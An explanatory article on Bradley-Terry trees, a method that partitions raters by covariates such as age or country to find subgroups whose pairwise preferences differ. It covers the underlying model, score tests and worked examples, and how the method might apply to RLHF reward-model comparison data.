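# Bradley-Terry trees for finding subgroups of raters with different preferences in RLHF comparison data

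## Pairwise comparisons and the assumption of one shared utility

A Bradley-Terry tree is a statistical method for finding groups of people whose preferences differ. It uses people's choices between pairs of things, together with known facts about those people, such as their age or country. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis (2011) introduced the method for psychological research in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*. Developers of language models now collect such choices in much larger quantities for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward learned from people's judgements of its answers. They mostly pool the choices, as though everyone had the same preferences up to some random error, and a tree can be used to check that assumption.

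### What raters compare

Each entry in RLHF comparison data consists of a prompt, two answers and a choice between them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models. In the prompt, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and a recent source is worth checking. The rater (called a judge or subject in the statistical literature) preferred GPT-4's answer. The choice alone doesn't show whether the rater knew the right name, liked the caveat, or just likes longer answers.

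*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a method that became the template for much of what followed. OpenAI selected about 40 contractors with a screening test and gave them detailed instructions. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 closely related comparisons from the same person.

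Some later datasets draw on a wider range of raters and record information about them. For the Community Alignment dataset, 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made a median of 67 comparisons each and were told to rely only on their own opinion, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). HUMAINE, a public leaderboard, holds 174,000 votes between pairs of language models. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), each vote is stored with details that include the rater's age, country of residence, ethnicity and political affiliation. A Bradley-Terry tree needs such details, called rater covariates, to split raters into subgroups.

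Developers use comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Training recipes have added many stages since InstructGPT, and much of the reinforcement learning now uses problems with checkable solutions, but developers still use preference scores. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, mixes checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

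### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual link between scores and choices is much older than language models. Ernst Zermelo worked it out for chess in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, a history that Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace in detail. Every item i, meaning whatever people are comparing, has a positive number π_i, its worth. The chance that i beats j is i's share of the two worths:

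P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

It is often handier to work with the log-worth u_i = log π_i, which can be any number and plays the part of utility. The same formula then becomes

P(i beats j) = σ(u_i − u_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and the chance depends on nothing but the difference between the two log-worths.

In an invented example, raters compare three kinds of answer to medical questions: a direct answer, a hedged answer and a refusal, with worths 6, 3 and 1. The direct answer beats the hedged one with probability 6/(6+3), or 67%. The hedged answer beats the refusal 75% of the time, and the direct answer beats the refusal 86% of the time. In odds, these are 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 6 to 1, and the third is the product of the first two. The model has only two free parameters for the three pairs, so any two of the probabilities determine the third. It can therefore be wrong even about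 a single rater, because no set of worths fits someone who usually prefers direct to hedged, hedged to refusal, and refusal to direct. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limitation with rock-paper-scissors.

One common explanation for the randomness in raters' choices is that a rater forms an impression of each answer, equal to its log-worth plus a random error, and picks the answer whose impression is higher. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the exact choice probabilities. Even a rater whose tastes never change will then choose the hedged answer over the direct one a third of the time.

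### From a table of worths to a reward model

With three items, fitting the model means estimating three log-worths, one for each item. This doesn't work for training a language model, because nearly every answer is new. The reward model is instead a learned function r(x, y) that scores an answer y to a prompt x. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early project on summaries of Reddit posts, trained such a function to predict the log odds that raters would judge a summary the better one.

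Write y_w for the answer the rater chose and y_l for the one that lost. Putting r in the place of u gives

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Fitting by maximum likelihood means making the observed choices as probable as possible, or, what comes to the same thing, making the average of the negative logarithm as small as possible. For one comparison that is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

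which is the standard reward-model loss. Nothing has changed except where the utilities come from. Liu and colleagues make the connection plain with a simple case: if the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer, training the reward model is logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features. Give every item its own yes-or-no feature and the old table comes back.

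Suppose the current scores put one answer 1.10 ahead of another, which corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. A rater who agrees pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.25, the size of the loss's slope, and a rater who disagrees pushes it down with a strength of 0.75. The pushes cancel when three raters agree for every one who disagrees. So with enough data on that pair and a flexible enough function, a 75–25 split produces a gap of 1.10, whether every rater picks the first answer 75% of the time or three quarters of them always pick it and the rest always pick the other.

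### What the choices leave open

Adding 10 to every log-worth leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the probabilities stay the same. Comparisons can therefore determine log-worths only up to an additive constant, or worths up to a common factor. By convention, statisticians set one item's log-worth to zero, make the log-worths sum to zero, or make the worths sum to 1. Under the last convention, the three medical answers have worths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

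A reward model's scores are even less constrained, because raters compare answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that adding a separate constant to the scores for each prompt leaves the likelihood unchanged. If a poem scores 4 and a piece of code written for a different prompt scores 2, we can't tell which one raters like more. OpenAI's team had to choose a zero point for InstructGPT, and shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstration answers averaged zero. The same limit applies to comparing groups of raters. We can test whether older raters put a bigger distance between hedged answers and refusals than younger raters do, but not whether older raters like all the answers more.

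*ResponseRank* (2025) explains that, for a fixed set of items, even the differences in log-worth can be estimated only if the wins link all the items together. However the items are divided into two sets, each set must contain an item that has beaten one in the other. Otherwise the estimates diverge to infinity or have no common scale. A table of log-worths therefore requires items that recur. In RLHF data, individual answers rarely recur, but types of answer and the models that wrote the answers can.

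Sometimes a rater has no preference, and the plain model has no room for that. Roger Davidson's 1970 extension adds a third outcome. In a comparison of i and j, the chances of a win for i, a win for j and a tie are in the proportions

π_i : π_j : ν√(π_i π_j)

where ν, which cannot be negative, governs how common ties are. With ν = 0.5, the direct answer beats the hedged one 54% of the time, loses 27% of the time and ties 19% of the time. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, list the properties that make this version attractive. Ties are likeliest between items of equal worth, where their chance is ν/(2 + ν), here 20%. Once ties are set aside, the remaining wins follow the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula (54 to 27 is still 2 to 1). *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) carries the idea into a method that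 trains language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. Strobl and colleagues include ν among the quantities that their trees estimate, which means a tree can in principle separate raters who readily call a tie from raters who seldom do, even if they like the same things.

### Three claims in one assumption

None of the formulas above has a subscript for the rater. Liu and colleagues spell out what that amounts to: all raters share one preference mechanism, whoever gives the label. Call this the shared utility assumption. It is really a bundle of claims, and they can fail separately:

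- Every rater puts the items in the same order.
- Every rater spaces them in the same proportions, so that if the step from refusal to hedged is larger than the step from hedged to direct for one rater, it is larger by the same ratio for all.
- Every rater's choices contain the same amount of random error, relative to the size of those steps.

Variations of the medical example can violate each of these assumptions. The first row below describes what every rater would be like if the pooled model were correct.

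| Rater | Worths (direct, hedged, refusal) | Direct beats hedged | Hedged beats refusal | Direct beats refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared utility | 6, 3, 1 | 67% | 75% | 86% |
| Different order | 3, 6, 1 | 33% | 86% | 75% |
| Same order, different spacing | 6, 5, 1 | 55% | 83% | 86% |
| Same order and spacing, more error | 2.45, 1.73, 1 | 59% | 63% | 71% |

The rater in the last row has half the original log-worths, so every probability moves towards 50%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which doubling the noise lowers a rater's accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%. Economists call this kind of variation scale heterogeneity, which Hess and Train (2017) define as differences between people in how much factors outside the model affect their choices, relative to the factors inside it.

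A rater who chooses carelessly and one who chooses carefully but hardly minds which answer wins can leave identical records. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that when noise varies from prompt to prompt, two-way choices reveal only the reward gap divided by the noise. The same algebra holds when noise varies from rater to rater. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) keep one reward function for everyone but multiply it by a factor that depends on the rater's characteristics. Ordinary RLHF is the special case in which this factor is 1 for every rater.

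The direct answer is still the best one for all raters if they differ only in their errors. But if they rank the answers differently, there is no single best answer to train towards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the pooled score then summarises a rule for aggregating people rather than a neutral human preference.

A high agreement rate is weak evidence that raters share one utility. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all pairs of answers were alike and each contractor independently chose the more popular answer with probability p, two contractors would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 72.6% when p is about 0.84. But the agreement rate would be the same if 84% of the contractors always preferred one answer and 16% always preferred the other. The shared utility assumption holds exactly for the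 first team but fails for the second, whose two groups have opposite preferences.

Asking the same people again would tell the two teams apart, since the members of the second would never change their minds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat their judgements after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested their models only on strong ones. The sample is very small and the task is a special one, but the participants disagreed with themselves often enough that a disagreement between raters may not reflect a difference in taste.

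Without repeated judgements, recorded rater characteristics might still help distinguish inconsistency within raters from disagreement between them, and show where the three claims fail in existing comparison data. Nobody seems to have published a Bradley-Terry tree fitted to RLHF data, but the procedure is clear. The tree would start with one set of log-worths for all raters and test whether individual raters' departures from it vary systematically with age, country or another covariate. If they did, it would divide the raters, fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each group, and repeat the test within each group until it found no significant pattern or the groups became too small.

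## How a Bradley-Terry tree is grown

Researchers who suspect that younger and older people have different preferences have often fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each group. This requires them to assume in advance that age matters and to choose a cutoff age. Strobl and colleagues' algorithm instead searches for both the covariate and the cutoff by repeating the cycle of fitting, testing and dividing outlined above. When the tests find a change, the algorithm selects the covariate with the strongest evidence of change and splits the raters in two at the value that most improves the fit. The final groups are the tree's leaves.

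The same procedure works for many other models. Achim Zeileis, Torsten Hothorn and Kurt Hornik published it in 2008 as model-based recursive partitioning, a relative of the older classification and regression trees. A regression tree groups people with similar values of an outcome, such as income, while a model-based tree groups people whose data fit the same model with the same parameters. In a medical example from Zeileis and Hothorn's *Parties, Models, Mobsters*, the link between blood glucose and diabetes among 768 Pima Indian women depends on body mass index and, among the heavier women, on age. In a Bradley-Terry tree the parameters are log-worths, so the algorithm splits raters where the fitted preference scale changes.

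### How far each rater departs from the pooled model

Suppose many raters compared the three kinds of medical answer from the earlier example, and the model fitted to all their comparisons gives worths of 6 for the direct answer, 3 for the hedged answer and 1 for the refusal. One rater chose the hedged answer over both others, and the direct answer over the refusal. Under this model, someone who judges all three pairs chooses the direct answer 6/9 + 6/7 = 1.52 times on average, but this rater chose it only once.

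| Item | Wins from this rater | Expected wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 1.52 | −0.52 |
| Hedged answer | 2 | 1.08 | +0.92 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0.39 | −0.39 |

The differences in the last column make up the rater's score contribution, which is the derivative of that rater's log-likelihood with respect to the parameters. For log-worths, this derivative equals actual wins minus expected wins. A positive value means that this rater's comparisons, taken alone, would raise the item's log-worth.

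The three numbers always sum to zero, so one of them is redundant. With k items, each rater therefore contributes k − 1 separate numbers, one for each free log-worth. If raters can declare ties, a tie counts as half a win for each item, and each rater contributes one more number, which is their number of ties minus the expected number.

Maximum likelihood picks the log-worths at which the raters' contributions sum to zero, whether or not the raters have the same tastes. Evidence that tastes differ therefore comes from how the contributions are spread over the raters. Merkle and Zeileis, in *Tests of measurement invariance without subgroups*, use the contributions much like regression residuals. If one set of parameters holds for everybody, the contributions scatter randomly around zero, but if it fails for some subgroup, that subgroup's contributions tend to fall on one side of zero. A single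 rater who likes hedged answers is no evidence against the pooled model, because a few such raters are likely even if the model is right. If nearly all of them were over 50, that would be evidence against it.

### Testing one covariate

The test comes from econometrics, where researchers wanted to test whether a relationship between economic variables had changed at an unknown date. Zeileis (2005) showed in *A Unified Approach to Structural Change Tests* that several families of these tests share one construction. In *Generalized M‐fluctuation tests for parameter instability*, Zeileis and Hornik (2007) set out the general class from which the tree's tests come. Economists order their observations by time, whereas the tree-growing algorithm orders raters by age or any other numeric covariate.

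The procedure then adds up the score contributions in order of age, starting with the youngest rater. If age makes no difference, the running total for each item fluctuates around zero. If younger raters like an item more than the pooled model predicts, its total rises steadily, peaks near the age at which preferences change, and falls as older raters are added. The total always ends at zero because the contributions from all raters sum to zero.

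To judge whether a peak is higher than chance would produce, the totals need a common scale. The cumulative score process supplies it:

W(t) = J^(−1/2) · n^(−1/2) · [s₍₁₎ + s₍₂₎ + … + s₍ₘ₎], where m is nt rounded down

Here n is the number of raters, s₍ᵢ₎ is the score contribution of the i-th rater in order of age, and t is the fraction of raters included so far, which runs from 0 to 1. J is the estimated covariance matrix of the contributions:

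J = (1/n) · [s₁s₁ᵀ + s₂s₂ᵀ + … + sₙsₙᵀ]

Multiplying by J^(−1/2) puts the components on the same scale and removes the correlation between them. They are correlated because a rater who gives more wins to one item has fewer to give to the others.

Strobl and colleagues omit the factor 1/n from the covariance estimate in both their 2009 technical report and the journal article. The version above includes it, following Zeileis. A test programmed from the printed formula would give statistics n times too small and would almost never find a split. The omission can't have affected the published results, because with the printed formula the statistic for a yes-or-no covariate could never exceed 1, and theirs go up to nearly 20.

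When the same parameters hold for all raters and the sample is large, W behaves like a Brownian bridge, a random path that starts and ends at zero. Statisticians know how far such a path tends to stray, and can therefore attach a p-value to a summary of it. For a numeric covariate the summary is

S = max over i of ‖W(i/n)‖² / [(i/n)(1 − i/n)]

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared components. The division is there because a path pinned at both ends strays furthest in the middle, and without it the test would favour cutpoints near the median. The maximum runs over all positions except those too close to either end, where one of the two groups would be tiny.

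If the researcher had chosen a single cutpoint before seeing the data, the statistic at that point would follow a chi-squared distribution. The algorithm instead takes the largest value over many cutpoints, which will often be fairly large by chance. As Merkle and Zeileis explain, the unknown cutpoint is in effect one more parameter to fit, so the maximum has to be compared with its own distribution, which has higher critical values.

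Categories such as gender or country have no order along which to add things up. For a covariate with Q categories, the algorithm sums the contributions within each one:

S = Σ over q of (n/n_q) · ‖Δ_q W‖²

where n_q is the number of raters in category q and Δ_q W is the amount by which they move the process. This statistic is the same in whatever order one lists the categories, and follows a chi-squared distribution with (Q − 1) × p degrees of freedom, where p is the number of free parameters in the Bradley-Terry model.

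Levels of education fall between the two cases, since they have an order but only a few values. By default, Zeileis and Hothorn treat them as plain categories. The test for categories can still detect any kind of difference, but it does not use the order. Their software also offers tests that do, but these take longer to compute. They suggest the same treatment for a numeric variable with only a dozen or so distinct values, which would include ages recorded in bands.

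### A test worked by hand

In an invented sample, 200 raters each choose once between answer A and answer B, and the only covariate is whether a rater is younger or older. Seventy of the 100 younger raters choose A, as do 45 of the 100 older raters.

The pooled model gives A a 57.5% chance of winning, since 115 of the 200 raters chose it. Every rater who chose A therefore has a score contribution of 1 − 0.575 = +0.425, and every rater who chose B has one of −0.575. For the younger raters the sum is 70 × 0.425 − 30 × 0.575 = +12.5, and for the older raters it is −12.5. The variance J is 0.575 × 0.425 = 0.244. Scaled as the formula requires, each group moves the process by 12.5 / √(200 × 0.244) = 1.79, up for the younger raters and down for the older ones. The square of that is 3.20. Each group is half of the sample, so n/n_q is 2, and

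S = 2 × 3.20 + 2 × 3.20 = 12.8

With two categories and one free log-worth, the test has one degree of freedom and the p-value is about 0.0004, so the algorithm would split the raters. A's estimated chance of winning would be 70% in one leaf and 45% in the other.

Pearson's chi-squared test gives the same number for the two-by-two table of age group and choice. So in the smallest case, the tree's test is the familiar comparison of two percentages. The rest of the method handles several items at once and covariates without a predefined split point.

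The result also depends heavily on the number of raters. If 14 of 20 younger raters and 9 of 20 older raters chose A, the percentages would be the same, but the statistic would be 2.6 and the p-value 0.11, so the algorithm would leave all 40 raters in one group.

### Choosing where to split

A dataset usually has several covariates, and testing more of them makes it more likely that at least one will have a small p-value by chance. By default the software applies a Bonferroni correction, which in its simplest form multiplies each p-value by the number of covariates tested. If the smallest corrected p-value is below the significance level, usually 5%, the algorithm splits on the covariate with that p-value.

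A numeric covariate still needs a cutpoint. For each candidate, the algorithm fits one Bradley-Terry model to the raters below it and another to the raters above it, adds up the two log-likelihoods, and keeps the cutpoint with the highest sum. Suppose the 200 raters mentioned earlier fall into four age bands of 50, and that 36, 34, 24 and 21 of them chose A, from the youngest band to the oldest.

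| Cut after age | Running total of scores | Score statistic at this cut | Log-likelihood of the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 7.25 | 5.7 | −133.4 |
| 44 | 12.50 | 12.8 | −129.9 |
| 59 | 7.75 | 6.6 | −133.1 |

The pooled model has a log-likelihood of −136.4. The best cut comes after age 44, where the running total also peaks, and splitting there improves the log-likelihood by 6.5. Twice that improvement is the likelihood-ratio statistic, 12.9, which is close to the score statistic of 12.8. The two statistics are equivalent in large samples, but the likelihood ratio requires fitting two new models for every possible cut, while the score statistic needs only the pooled model. To test another covariate, the algorithm reorders the same contributions.

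Choosing the covariate before looking for the cutpoint also avoids a selection bias. Some tree methods try every cut on every covariate and keep whichever fits best. Fokkema and Zeileis (2024), in *Subgroup detection in linear growth curve models*, point out that this favours covariates with many possible cutpoints. Age might have 60 possible cuts and a yes-or-no question only one, so age has more chances to fit well by luck. Giving each covariate a single p-value that already accounts for the search over cutpoints removes this advantage.

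A covariate with two categories can be split in only one way. If there are more than two, the algorithm tries every way of sorting them into two groups. The five countries in the Community Alignment data, for example, could be split in 15 ways.

The researcher sets the significance level and the minimum group size. Strobl and colleagues used 5% and five raters in their examples. They advise a stricter level when the sample is very large, since the tree may otherwise grow too complex. They also advise a larger minimum group size when there are many items, since each leaf needs enough raters to estimate its own set of log-worths. The researcher can also grow a large tree and prune it afterwards.

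The search is greedy. At each step it takes the best available split, without checking whether a different first split would have led to a better tree. If it makes no split, the result supports only the conclusion Zeileis and Hothorn draw, that the tests could not reject stable parameters. The example with 40 raters shows that this may mean little in a small sample.

### 192 raters and six contestants

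Strobl and colleagues demonstrated the method on judgements of attractiveness. Psychologists at the University of Tübingen had shown 192 people photographs of the six finalists in the 2007 season of the television contest *Germany's Next Topmodel*. Half of the participants were women, and ages ranged from 15 to 77. Each participant had to choose the more attractive woman in each of the 15 possible pairs, which produced 2,880 choices. The covariates were gender, age and the answers to three questions about the programme.

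The tests on the full sample came out as follows. The p-values include the correction for five covariates.

| Covariate | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32.36 | 0.0008 |
| Watched the season regularly | 19.84 | 0.0067 |
| Gender | 17.09 | 0.0217 |
| Recognised the women or knew the show | 12.63 | 0.1283 |
| Saw the final or knew who won | 6.76 | 0.7452 |

One can check the gender row by hand. Six items leave five free log-worths, and a statistic of 17.09 on five degrees of freedom has an uncorrected p-value of 0.0043, which becomes 0.0217 when multiplied by five. For age, searching for a cutpoint makes the p-value larger. If age had been a yes-or-no question, a statistic of 32.36 would have had a corrected p-value of about 0.00003. Because 32.36 is the largest statistic over many possible cutpoints, the corrected p-value is 0.0008, about thirty times larger. Age still has the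 smallest p-value, so the tree splits first on age. It makes the cut after 52, where the log-likelihood is highest.

Gender and whether someone watched the season regularly were also significant in the full sample, but the algorithm doesn't reuse those results. It fits a new model to each age group and tests again. Among people up to 52, it splits regular viewers from the rest (p = 0.017), then splits the rest by gender (p = 0.007), which gives four leaves in total. The worths in each row sum to 1, apart from rounding, and the contestants appear in finishing order, winner first.

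| Leaf | Raters | Barbara | Anni | Hana | Fiona | Mandy | Anja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 52, regular viewers | 35 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Up to 52, other men | 71 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Up to 52, other women | 56 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Over 52 | 30 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The log-worths that Zeileis and Hothorn report for the same tree imply that Hana beats Barbara 67% of the time among the regular viewers and 60% among the other men, but only 38% among the other women and 37% among people over 52. The gap is wider for Anni against Anja. Anni wins 77% of the time among the regular viewers and 21% among the oldest group. A pooled model would give all four groups the same probability for each pair.

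The cut at 52 is a good argument for searching for the cutpoint instead of fixing it in advance. The Tübingen psychologists had balanced their sample around age 30, so that would have been the natural place to divide it. Splitting there would have mixed the oldest group with people in their thirties and forties and diluted the difference that the tree found. But the leaf for people over 52 contains only 30 raters, so the exact boundary shouldn't be taken too seriously.

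The tree identifies a group whose choices differ, but it does not show why they differ. Strobl and colleagues suggest that the regular viewers rated Hana so highly because they had come to know the contestants' personalities. That could be right, but people were not randomly assigned to watch the programme, so those who chose to watch it may have had different tastes from the start.

### 303 students and six universities

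The second application uses a survey in which Dittrich, Hatzinger and Katzenbeisser asked 303 first-year students at the Vienna University of Economics and Business where they would rather go, given pairs of partner universities in London, Paris, Milan, St Gallen, Barcelona and Stockholm. Students could declare a tie. The survey accidentally left out the pair Paris and Milan for 91 students, but Strobl and colleagues could still fit the tree.

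The tree uses four of the seven covariates. The first split separates 49 students with good Italian from 254 without it. Those with good Italian are then split by whether they also have good Spanish. For the eight who have both, Barcelona's worth is 0.43, about twice London's 0.21. The 41 with only Italian rate Milan (0.34) not far behind London (0.43). Students without good Italian are split on French, and those with good French are split again by field of study. The 60 who study commerce prefer Paris to London (0.42 to 0.33), while the 105 in other fields prefer London to Paris (0.40 to 0.23). The 89 students without good Italian or French put London far ahead of everywhere else.

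The tree contains interactions, meaning that the effect of one covariate depends on the value of another. Field of study makes a difference only among students who speak French, presumably because the others don't regard Paris as a realistic choice. The analyst didn't have to specify that combination beforehand.

A tree can exaggerate interactions, however. After the first split, each covariate is tested separately in each branch, with fewer raters each time. Even a covariate with the same effect on everyone may therefore pass the test in a large branch and fail in a small one. The tree splits on Spanish only among the students with good Italian. This suggests an interaction but doesn't test for one, and it depends on a leaf of eight people.

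### What the tree adds to a model specified in advance

Dittrich and colleagues had analysed the same survey in 1998 with a different kind of model, which builds the covariates into the log-worths. In its simplest form, the log-worth of item i for a rater with covariate value x is

u_i(x) = α_i + β_i x

If x is 1 for students with good French and 0 for the rest, β_i is how much good French raises the log-worth of university i relative to the reference university. The researcher chooses the covariates, the form of their effects and which of them interact.

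Those decisions multiply quickly. With six universities, each covariate needs five coefficients, so seven covariates need 35, and allowing all 21 pairs of covariates to interact would add another 105. Dittrich and colleagues therefore had to choose which terms to include. The tree describes the same students with five leaves, each with five log-worths and a parameter for ties, and the relevant covariates were selected from the data. All four were also in the 1998 model, which is reassuring about both methods.

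The form of the effect matters most for numeric covariates. The formula above, with x as age in years, assumes that log-worths change as much between 20 and 30 as between 60 and 70. If middle-aged people differ from both the young and the old, a straight line can miss the difference entirely, but a tree can find it with two cuts. A tree is less suited to preferences that change gradually with age, because it has to approximate them with a series of steps, and each added step splits the raters into smaller groups.

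A model specified in advance requires assumptions, but it provides effect sizes. In the invented sample of 200 raters, the estimated effect of being in the younger group would be an increase of 1.05 in A's log-worth relative to B's, with a standard error of 0.30. The tree gives only the values for the two leaves, 70% and 45%, though with one split the reader can work out the difference. In the contestant data, the tree gives no overall effect of gender, although gender was significant in the sample as a whole. It shows a difference between men and women only among those who are at most 52 and did not watch regularly. The tree also lacks valid standard errors for the differences between its leaves, because the algorithm chose the splits using the same data. Fokkema and Zeileis handle this problem by estimating the leaves again on a fresh sample.

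Strobl and colleagues therefore recommend the older models for testing a specific hypothesis about how people choose, and the tree when little is known about which covariates matter. Rater disagreement in RLHF data is mostly the second kind of case.

### Later methods that restore effect sizes

Two later methods are designed to keep the automatic search and also report coefficients. *The Bradley–Terry Regression Trunk approach for Modeling Preference Data with Small Trees* starts from a regression model in which every covariate has its ordinary effect on the log-worths, as in the work of Dittrich and colleagues. The algorithm then adds a small tree, the trunk, which represents only interactions. A researcher would get a coefficient for gender across the whole sample and, if the data supported it, an extra term for men over 52. The algorithm chooses splits by how much they improve the fit,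 not by score tests. The available implementation does not handle unordered categorical covariates with several values, such as country.

Wiedermann, Frick and Merkle proposed the other method in 2021. They wanted to know for whom a treatment works, so they distinguished between a focal variable, whose effect is being studied, and the covariates used for splitting. Each leaf contains a log-linear Bradley-Terry model that includes the focal variable, and the algorithm splits where the model's parameters change. Suppose half of the raters received instructions that stress accuracy and the other half received instructions that stress helpfulness. An ordinary Bradley-Terry tree could at most split on the instructions. The log-linear variant would estimate how much the instructions shift the log-worths in each leaf, and could show that they strongly affect new raters but hardly affect experienced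 ones. The focal variable has to be chosen beforehand, so this method again requires some advance specification.

### Software and later uses

Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis published their method and both of their datasets in psychotree, a free package for the statistical language R. Its function `bttree` takes the comparisons and a list of covariates and returns the tree. R Documentation's *Bradley-Terry Trees* gives code that reproduces the two applications in a few lines each. Given a new rater's covariates, the function also predicts the worths, the ranking or the favourite item by following the splits down to a leaf. psychotree's *Recursive Partitioning Based on Psychometric Models* shows that the package now also includes trees for other models of test answers and choices, such as Rasch trees, which are used to find exam questions that are unexpectedly hard for some groups of pupils.

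People still use Bradley-Terry trees, mostly outside machine learning. *A gamified choice experiment of traditional African vegetable varieties in West Africa* combines the Bradley-Terry model with recursive partitioning to group people by the traits they value in a vegetable, using choices from 189 farmers, 127 traders and 1,336 consumers. In *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026), the items are recommendation algorithms and the raters are datasets, with the algorithm that performs better on a dataset counted as preferred. The ranking of the algorithms was largely stable across datasets that record the order of users' actions, but for other datasets it depended mostly on the numbers of users and interactions. Someone with a new dataset can follow the tree's splits to get a predicted ranking without running any of the algorithms.

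## Fitting the tree to the comparisons that train reward models

Strobl and colleagues' two applications had six items each, and nearly every participant judged all 15 pairs. By contrast, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes RLHF data as comparisons from an infinite set of possible answers, with a randomly chosen rater for each query. Individual answers rarely recur, and each rater sees at most a tiny share of them.

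This rules out estimating a separate log-worth for each answer, because the wins would not link all the answers together. Even InstructGPT's rankings would link them only in separate groups of four to nine. Fang and colleagues order applications of the Bradley-Terry model from dense to sparse, and comparisons of RLHF answers are sparser than any of them. In American football the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of teams, while in tennis and chess it grows only a little faster than the number of players.

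The tree therefore needs something that recurs across comparisons, such as the models that wrote the answers, labelled types of answer, measurable features like length, or the errors of an existing reward model. Nobody appears to have published such a tree for RLHF data as of December 2026, so the calculations below show only how much data such a tree would need and what it could detect.

### Treating models as items

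The simplest choice is to treat the models as the items, as public leaderboards do. If m(A) is the model that wrote answer A, then

P(A beats B) = σ(u_m(A) − u_m(B))

and the tree looks for rater covariates along which the models' log-worths change. A rater can take part after a single comparison. That rater's score contribution has entries for two models and zeros for all the others, but the running totals in the test still build up over many raters.

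*Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2019) shows that a tree can work when each person sees only a few items. The paper's package, PlackettLuce, grows trees from rankings as well as from pairs. In one dataset, from a trial of ten bean varieties in Nicaragua, each farmer grew three varieties, ranked them, and said whether each was better or worse than the local one. The tree divided 842 records into three leaves. It first separated 306 records from places with warm nights, where the variety INTA Sequia did best, and then divided the rest by growing season. Every farmer compared varieties with the local one, which helped connect the network of comparisons. A team collecting RLHF data could get the same benefit by including one reference model in every rater's comparisons.

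For HUMAINE, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*) collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons of 28 models from each of 22 demographic groups. Twenty-eight models make 378 pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model of them has 27 free log-worths, plus one more parameter if raters can declare ties. A group with 1,850 comparisons has an average of about five for each pair and 132 for each model, since each comparison involves two models.

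That is enough for a rough ranking. If the comparisons were spread evenly, the models were close in strength and there were no ties, the difference in log-worth between any two models would have a standard error of about 0.24. An estimated 50% chance of one model beating another would then be compatible with a true chance between 38% and 62%. Comparing two groups of this size is harder still. If one model's estimated chance of beating another were 50% in one group, it would have to be about 66% in the other for a test of that pair alone to be significant at the 5% level.

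The tree's test combines the evidence on all 27 log-worths, so many small shifts can be significant together even when no single shift is. The analyst may then have a convincing split but very little idea which models caused it. Splitting one of these groups in half would leave an average of 2.4 comparisons per pair in each half.

A tree of models also has limited use for training. Developers often collect several answers from the model they are training, and a comparison between two answers from the same model gives no information about the models' log-worths. Even with many models, a leaf might show that older raters prefer one model to another, but a developer would still have to find out what those raters liked about its answers. The finding also soon goes out of date, because companies replace their models within months.

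### Labelled types of answer

The earlier medical example already used types of answer as items: direct answers, hedged answers and refusals. To apply this to real data, someone has to label every answer. If t(A) is the type of answer A, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(u_t(A) − u_t(B))

With three types, each leaf has only two free log-worths, so the result is easy to read. A developer could learn, for example, that one group of raters dislikes refusals much more than another does.

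The tree can't use comparisons between two answers of the same type. Suppose half of all answers are direct, 40% are hedged and 10% are refusals. If answers are paired at random, 42% of comparisons are between two answers of the same type. Another 10% are between a direct answer and a refusal, and only 8% are between a hedged answer and a refusal. Using finer types would exclude fewer comparisons, but each new type adds a log-worth to every leaf.

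Labelling thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most teams would use a language model. Petrova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe the conversations in their data, but didn't use its output in the rankings. In a tree of answer types, the estimates depend directly on the labels, so labelling mistakes can produce false splits.

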